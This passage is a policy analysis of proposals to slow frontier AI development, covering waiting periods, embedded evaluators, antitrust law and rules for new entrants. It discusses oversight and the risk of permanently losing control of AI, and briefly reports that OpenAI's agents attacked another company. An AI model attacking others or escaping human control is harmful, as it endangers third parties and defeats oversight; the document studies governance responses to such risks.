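Amodei wrote about the subject again on November 30, outlining an American law. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and give the government broader powers to control the pace of frontier development. The government could block a release or an internal training run that put the public at unacceptable risk. States could set stricter rules, and companies that followed the law would still be liable for harm caused by carelessness, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

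The most specific part is the speed limit, which would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. An agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, according to Parekh.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. These are middle estimates, because the model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, gives wide ranges.

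| Measure | Delay before AI can fully automate AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait throughout the period of fast progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By comparison, postponing the first large stage of a model's training by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. A company can therefore make what looks like a large sacrifice without falling far behind its rivals.

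A waiting period should also work fairly well when new companies enter. Most entrants are months behind the leaders and already work with older models, so the rule would barely slow them, but it would not by itself let them overtake the leaders. It would become a problem for the leaders only if an entrant close behind them ignored it. A law could prevent that within the United States. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, may be more willing to pass one, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

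### What embedded evaluators can do

Embedded evaluators would uncover cheating sooner. Amodei wants these evaluators, from organizations such as METR, to check a company's safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. He considers embedding them the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to government supervisors who work inside banks.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that those supervisors rely on the threat of punishment. A bank that ignores them can face serious government penalties, while an AI company that invites evaluators in can presumably also ask them to leave. Karpf is right about the difference, but evaluators could still be useful without the power to punish. In the repeated game, the other companies do the punishing, and evaluators could give them the reliable news of cheating that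 they need.

If evaluators are to check whether companies keep an agreement, they must be free to tell rivals what they find. Anthropic removed some details from METR's findings because they could help competitors, so evaluators and companies will have to agree on what others may learn. Stating only whether a company has kept or broken a limit would reveal much less than a full report. Evaluators also need some protection from the companies that choose them, because they may be lenient to keep the business, just as garages that compete for customers pass too many vehicles at inspection.

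An entrant can avoid all this by not letting outside evaluators in. But investors, customers or recruits might start to ask why a new company had no evaluators if every established developer had them. That pressure would be weakest on a secretive neolab with patient investors and no products.

### Those who want more, and those who want none

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, but the American lead over China is far shorter. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first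 and the world would lose the technology's benefits.

Other critics see pacing as a way for the leading companies to protect themselves. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Trent (2026) writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the Trump adviser David Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would slow its rivals, which the company denies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous, but objects to letting the company that is winning decide how fast everyone should go.

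This criticism is weaker for speed limits on the most capable models, which should help challengers, than for measures that impose fixed costs. If a follower is seven months of progress behind and the leaders slow to half speed, it can close the gap in 14 months by keeping its own pace. In practice it would take longer, because a follower copies the leaders and would have less to copy. Breuer found that audit requirements reduced the number of new European companies, and fixed costs could also keep out an AI company with little money. If leaders support expensive audits and licenses but resist speed limits, the critics will have a good case.

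Some people deny that any slowdown is needed. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, rejects the idea that AI improving its own software will lead to an all-powerful system. It pointed out in June that American unemployment was only 4.3%, despite predictions that AI would eliminate jobs. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's evidence showed that AI was helpful in programming, not that it had made a great leap. He also said there was no chance of a slowdown.

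Events in the following months weakened the first part of this argument. OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as it had been a year before. The Internet Governance Project's point about enforcement is stronger. It argues that each government and company would have an incentive to break a moratorium, that nobody could force a large state to comply, and that effective monitoring would require surveillance of computing worldwide.

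The commercial success of AI also increases opposition to slowing it. About 40% of the value of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. A slowdown would therefore cost money to many people who have never worked for a developer, and the number of such people grows as more AI companies sell shares to the public.

### Competition law

American developers that agreed to slow down could be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But if an agreement fixes prices or limits output, they normally condemn it without considering any justification. Felstead, a specialist in antitrust and AI, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

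The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the danger is under control. Felstead compares three versions:

- If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that others will stop.
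- If each company signs a contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failure would still restrict another's products.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the legal risk is greatest.

The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help to prove that the companies had colluded.

A safety agreement may violate antitrust law even if the companies mean well. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because low prices would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause intended to prevent a catastrophe. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk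 of years of lawsuits, triple damages, and suits by state prosecutors, who can sue even if the federal government approves.

Few antitrust specialists support exempting AI safety agreements from antitrust law. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically mixed panel of experts whether developers should get an exemption. Most said no but wanted guidance from the authorities, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One expert said that industries have long used safety to justify standards that limit competition. The panel is small and its comments are anonymous, so they show the range of opinion better than how common each view is. Hanley and Rao go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), calling the companies' request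 for an exemption "a ruse".

New entrants make it harder to design a safety agreement that complies with antitrust law. An agreement among the leading developers is more likely to hold if they can stop outsiders from overtaking them, for instance by persuading suppliers not to sell chips to companies that haven't signed. But competitors who jointly cut off a rival's supplies are organizing a boycott, a classic antitrust violation. An agreement would carry less legal risk if it were open to any entrant on equal terms and an independent body ran the testing, though entrants could still refuse to join.

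Felstead explains that a law requiring every developer to stop at the same danger level would avoid most of these problems, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. It would also apply to companies founded after Congress passed it.

### Rules that cover entrants too

Governments and suppliers have several ways to constrain a company that has not signed a safety agreement. These methods differ in when they start to apply and in whether they favor companies that already have revenue.

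| Rule | When it reaches an entrant | Likely gap | Who bears more of the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| License before release | Before it releases its first frontier model | Models that stay inside the company | Entrants |
| Computing threshold | When a training run is large enough | Efficient methods that need less computing | The largest developers |
| Only older models in AI research | When it starts using AI in its research | Secret use | Leaders |
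| Minimum shares of computing for customers and safety | When it becomes a frontier company | False records | Companies without customers |
| Conditions on chips | When it buys or rents them | Old chips and other suppliers | Depends on the conditions |

Licensing is the most familiar method. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules resembling aircraft approval in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Frontier models above a computing threshold would need outside tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block unsafe releases, according to *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). An entrant would have to pass the same tests as everyone else. If the tests cost each company $100 million a year, that would be 0.2% of OpenAI's current run-rate revenue but half the money Mirendil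 has raised. A government that wanted both safety and competition could pay for the tests itself or charge companies according to their size.

A computing threshold exempts small companies from safety rules until they train a large model. But as training methods improve, models need less computing to reach the same ability. If the computing needed fell threefold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in about two years. A fixed threshold would then miss dangerous models, and lowering it would bring many harmless ones under the rules. An entrant could also start from another company's open-weight model and stay below the threshold, unless the law counted the computing used to train the original.

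The AI Futures Project suggested two simpler rules in August. One would let companies use only models at least nine months old in their AI research. The leaders would lose the most, since their newest models give them an advantage. The public could also use each model before companies used it to build the next one. Auditors would need to see how companies use AI internally, including companies that have released nothing.

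The other rule would require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish most of the safety results. OpenAI and Anthropic could earn money from the computing used for customers. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, would have to find customers or leave most of its chips idle. The rule would therefore favor developers whose revenue is already visible, and might push secretive neolabs into selling products earlier than they want to. Exempting companies without customers would solve this problem but let the least visible entrants avoid the rule.

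The AI Futures Project also considered limits on risk itself. In its example, outside assessors allow each of three frontier companies an average risk of about 1% a month of permanently losing control of AI, for a total risk of about 40%. The total would reach that level in about 17 months if the companies' risks are independent. Two more companies with the same allowance would raise the total to about 57%. To keep it at 40%, the government would have to lower each company's allowance to 0.6% a month. Established developers would therefore have to become safer every time another company reached the frontier, which would give them a reason to oppose entry. Lifland now thinks that rules based on such assessments are not the right way to pace AI for now, and prefers caps on the computing that companies use for research.

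Conditions set by chip suppliers could take effect earliest, because a company needs chips before it has a model. Nvidia or a cloud company could require large customers to report their biggest training runs and give evaluators access. A supplier acting alone would have little reason to do this, because customers could take their orders elsewhere. Nvidia also owns shares in many of the entrants it would be policing. If the law required every supplier to set these conditions, customers couldn't avoid them by switching, but Nvidia would still have a conflict of interest, so someone other than the supplier should decide whether a customer has complied.

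Chip rules also do not cover computing power that companies already own, and foreign developers can buy from other suppliers. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China, including one on chip security. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. That is longer than the present gap of four to eight months because followers would have less to copy. A domestic rule could therefore slow the frontier for some months even if no Chinese company agreed to it, but a slowdown of several years would require China to agree.
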